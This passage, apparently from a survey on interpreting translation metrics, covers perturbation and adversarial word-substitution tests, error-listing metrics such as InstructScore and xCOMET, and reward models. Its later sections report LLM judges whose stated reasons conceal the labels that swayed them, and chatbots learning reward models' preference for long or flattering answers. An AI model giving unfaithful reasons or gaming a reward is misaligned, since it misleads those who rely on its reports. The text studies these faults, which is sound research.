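An analyst can study a metric's scores without examining its internals by changing the text and running the metric again. If two translations score 0.84 and 0.91, the analyst could edit the worse one step by step until it matches the better one. Suppose that correcting a name alone raises the score to 0.88, correcting a verb alone raises it to 0.86, and correcting both raises it to 0.91. The separate gains of 0.04 and 0.02 account for 0.06 of the 0.07 gap, and the remaining 0.01 appears only when both words are correct.

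Researchers have done the same with large collections of translations. In 2021, Ananya Sai and others altered sentences, for example by adding negations or dropping words, and compared the change in each metric's score with the change a person would make. They first had to put all the metrics on a common scale, because a metric with a narrow range, such as BERTScore, would otherwise seem insensitive to every error.

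The difficulty of the test depends on the alternative the metric has to score lower. DEMETR, a dataset by Marzena Karpinska and others, tests whether a metric scores the original translation higher than a damaged copy. Yanran Chen and Steffen Eger set a harder task, in which a correct paraphrase with different words has to score higher than a false sentence with nearly the same words. They found that standard metrics often fail to detect wrong names and numbers. Similar tests can also reveal social bias. Tianxiang Sun and others checked whether a metric gave two sentences containing opposite stereotypes the same score against a neutral reference.

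Zouhar and colleagues found that the effect of changing a translation on its COMET score can depend on the language pair. They gave COMET fluent sentences unrelated to the source, then shuffled the words in each. The average score fell from 0.373 to 0.244 for English-to-German translation but only from 0.350 to 0.347 for Chinese-to-English. A test in one language pair is therefore weak evidence about another.

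All these tests find only the weaknesses someone thought to look for. In 2022, Leiter and colleagues tried to automate the search with three existing attack programs, which replace words in a text to change a model's output while keeping the meaning. They started with 440 German-to-English translations that every metric had placed in its top third, and used the programs to try to push the scores into the bottom third. Two of the programs often succeeded, especially against trained metrics.

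Most of these successful attacks had not preserved the sentence's meaning, so the metrics were right to lower their scores. Three of the paper's authors examined 240 of them and judged that only about 9 per cent had preserved the meaning, such as one that changed "a huge step" to "a massive step". More often, the program had turned something like "practiced several hours a day" into "practiced several calendar a dag". The 9 per cent is not an estimate for all the attacks, because the sample came from the most and least similar sentences. The three agreed fairly well on whether the meaning had changed, but much less on how badly. The programs had worked better on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich" does no harm in that task but is a serious error in a translation.

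Leiter and colleagues also searched for sentences that would get a chosen score. With "My cat is old" as the reference, BLEU gave "My cat lives since 17 years" 0.253 and the unrelated "My cat is at home" 0.427. With BLEURT, whose scores can be negative, the score rose from −0.514 to 0.115 for "My cat dates back two generations", which has roughly the right meaning but is not how anyone would put it. Readers can see from such examples which sentences a metric scores higher, without knowing anything about its vectors.

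### Metrics that list the errors

Some metrics are designed to report the errors themselves. Like professional annotators, they mark each error and deduct points according to its severity. In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the language model LLaMA to report the type, severity and location of each error, then explain it. GPT-4 generated the training examples by inserting errors into correct sentences and explaining them.

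InstructScore lists the errors in a translation and subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, with at most five errors per sentence. A translation with one major and two minor errors gets −7, and without the major error it would get −2. The list therefore explains the score exactly, as the cosines do for BERTScore. On Chinese-to-English translations from 2022, InstructScore was only slightly less accurate than COMET-22, with a Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.403 compared with 0.428.

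The list does not explain why the model counted something as a major error. The written explanation is meant to do that, but the model writes it after the severity, so it can't have influenced the severity of that error. It might influence only the errors that follow.

The explanations can also be wrong. In one case, InstructScore criticised a translation for the phrase "whole family loves reading", which appeared only in the reference. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 check the reports for ten kinds of failure and retrained the model on its best reports. Human raters then found 86 per cent of the explanations correct, up from 76 per cent, but the correlation with human scores barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.403. This suggests that the quality of the explanations is only loosely connected to the quality of the scores.

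xCOMET, introduced by Nuno Guerreiro and others, has one network that rates a translation and also marks the erroneous words. The marks and the rating draw on the same vectors, but the rating is not simply a tally of the marks, so a reader can't recalculate it from them.

At the 2025 WMT contest, Juraska and colleagues entered MetricX-25 to score translations and a separate model, GemSpanEval, to find errors. GemSpanEval, built on the largest Gemma 3 model, lists each error with its severity and category. If the erroneous words occur more than once in the translation, it adds the neighbouring words to show which occurrence is wrong. This list may help a translator, but it does not explain MetricX-25's scores, because GemSpanEval does not produce them.

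Finding the exact errors remains difficult. Juraska and colleagues compared the errors marked by metrics with those marked by people, character by character, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. GemSpanEval averaged 20.3 and xCOMET 20.5 over three language pairs. On one pair, Japanese to Chinese, a version of GemSpanEval that had seen the test data during training reached only 37. The researchers point out that the result depends heavily on the annotators, whose habits vary between years and languages. Part of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about where an error begins and ends.

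### Do the stated reasons drive the score?

General language models can score text and explain their scores in ordinary sentences, so they are the easiest metrics to ask for an explanation. They can also produce a score without giving reasons, as in the contest entry Pterodactyl.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by changing something irrelevant and seeing whether the verdict changes. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. With creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of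 its reasons.

Judges could mention a label and still be swayed by it. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57 per cent of its reasons, yet its choices shifted by 32 points. On creative writing, it mentioned them in only 5 per cent of its reasons, and its choices shifted by 29 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern, with reasons that never mentioned the labels. All these models are now old, and they chose between texts instead of scoring one, so newer judges may behave differently.

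Marioriyad and colleagues had the judges state their choice before their reason, the same order as in InstructScore's reports. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested the reverse order on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, with quotations as evidence. It then scores the summaries from these notes alone, without changing them. In most of the experiments, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so a label claiming that a language model had written one of them should have made no difference.

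When the researchers first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges that had answered directly changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts. With the notes written first, judges changed 5 to 22 per cent. Simply telling the judges to consider the four criteria did not help and made them more likely to prefer a summary padded with redundant text. Some of the improvement may come from the notes producing more ties, though a tie is the right answer when two summaries are equivalent.

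Tapwal and colleagues also report that direct judges rewrote their explanations heavily when the labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. The size of this effect is doubtful. They give an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, defined as (1 − cosine)/2. That would require cosines between −0.50 and −0.62, which are very unlikely for two explanations about the same summaries. In the tests with padded summaries, the distances for direct judges were a more believable 0.14 to 0.18.

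The paper treats stable reasons as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A judge could ignore every label and still give a false account of its reasons.

Using another language model to check the reasons is risky. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can process images as well as text. When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected them about 13 percentage points less often. They accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without the explanation, but only 10 per cent of those answers when the explanation contained no supporting argument.

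*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges assess explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings hardly separated the faithful explanations from the others (an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56). One judge did much better, with an AUROC of 0.97, when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. The paper concludes that only an exact check can show which judges are good enough to answer this second question. The exact check is easy for a text metric, because anyone can make the suggested change and run the metric again.

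### Reward models

Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are closely related to text metrics. The chatbot learns to write answers that score highly, so it can pick up a reward model's unnoticed preference for long or flattering answers. Recent methods for explaining reward models' scores resemble those for metrics. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and others introduced in 2024, predicts 19 ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity, and adds them up with weights that depend on the user's request. A 2025 paper, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead builds the score from the features of a sparse autoencoder. In both cases a reader can see what each part adds to the score, although the names of the parts may still be misleading. *RATE* (2024), by David Reber and others, tests reward models without examining their internals.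 A language model rewrites an answer to change one property, such as its length, and then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewritten versions, rather than one of them with the original, helps to cancel the other changes that rewriting introduces.
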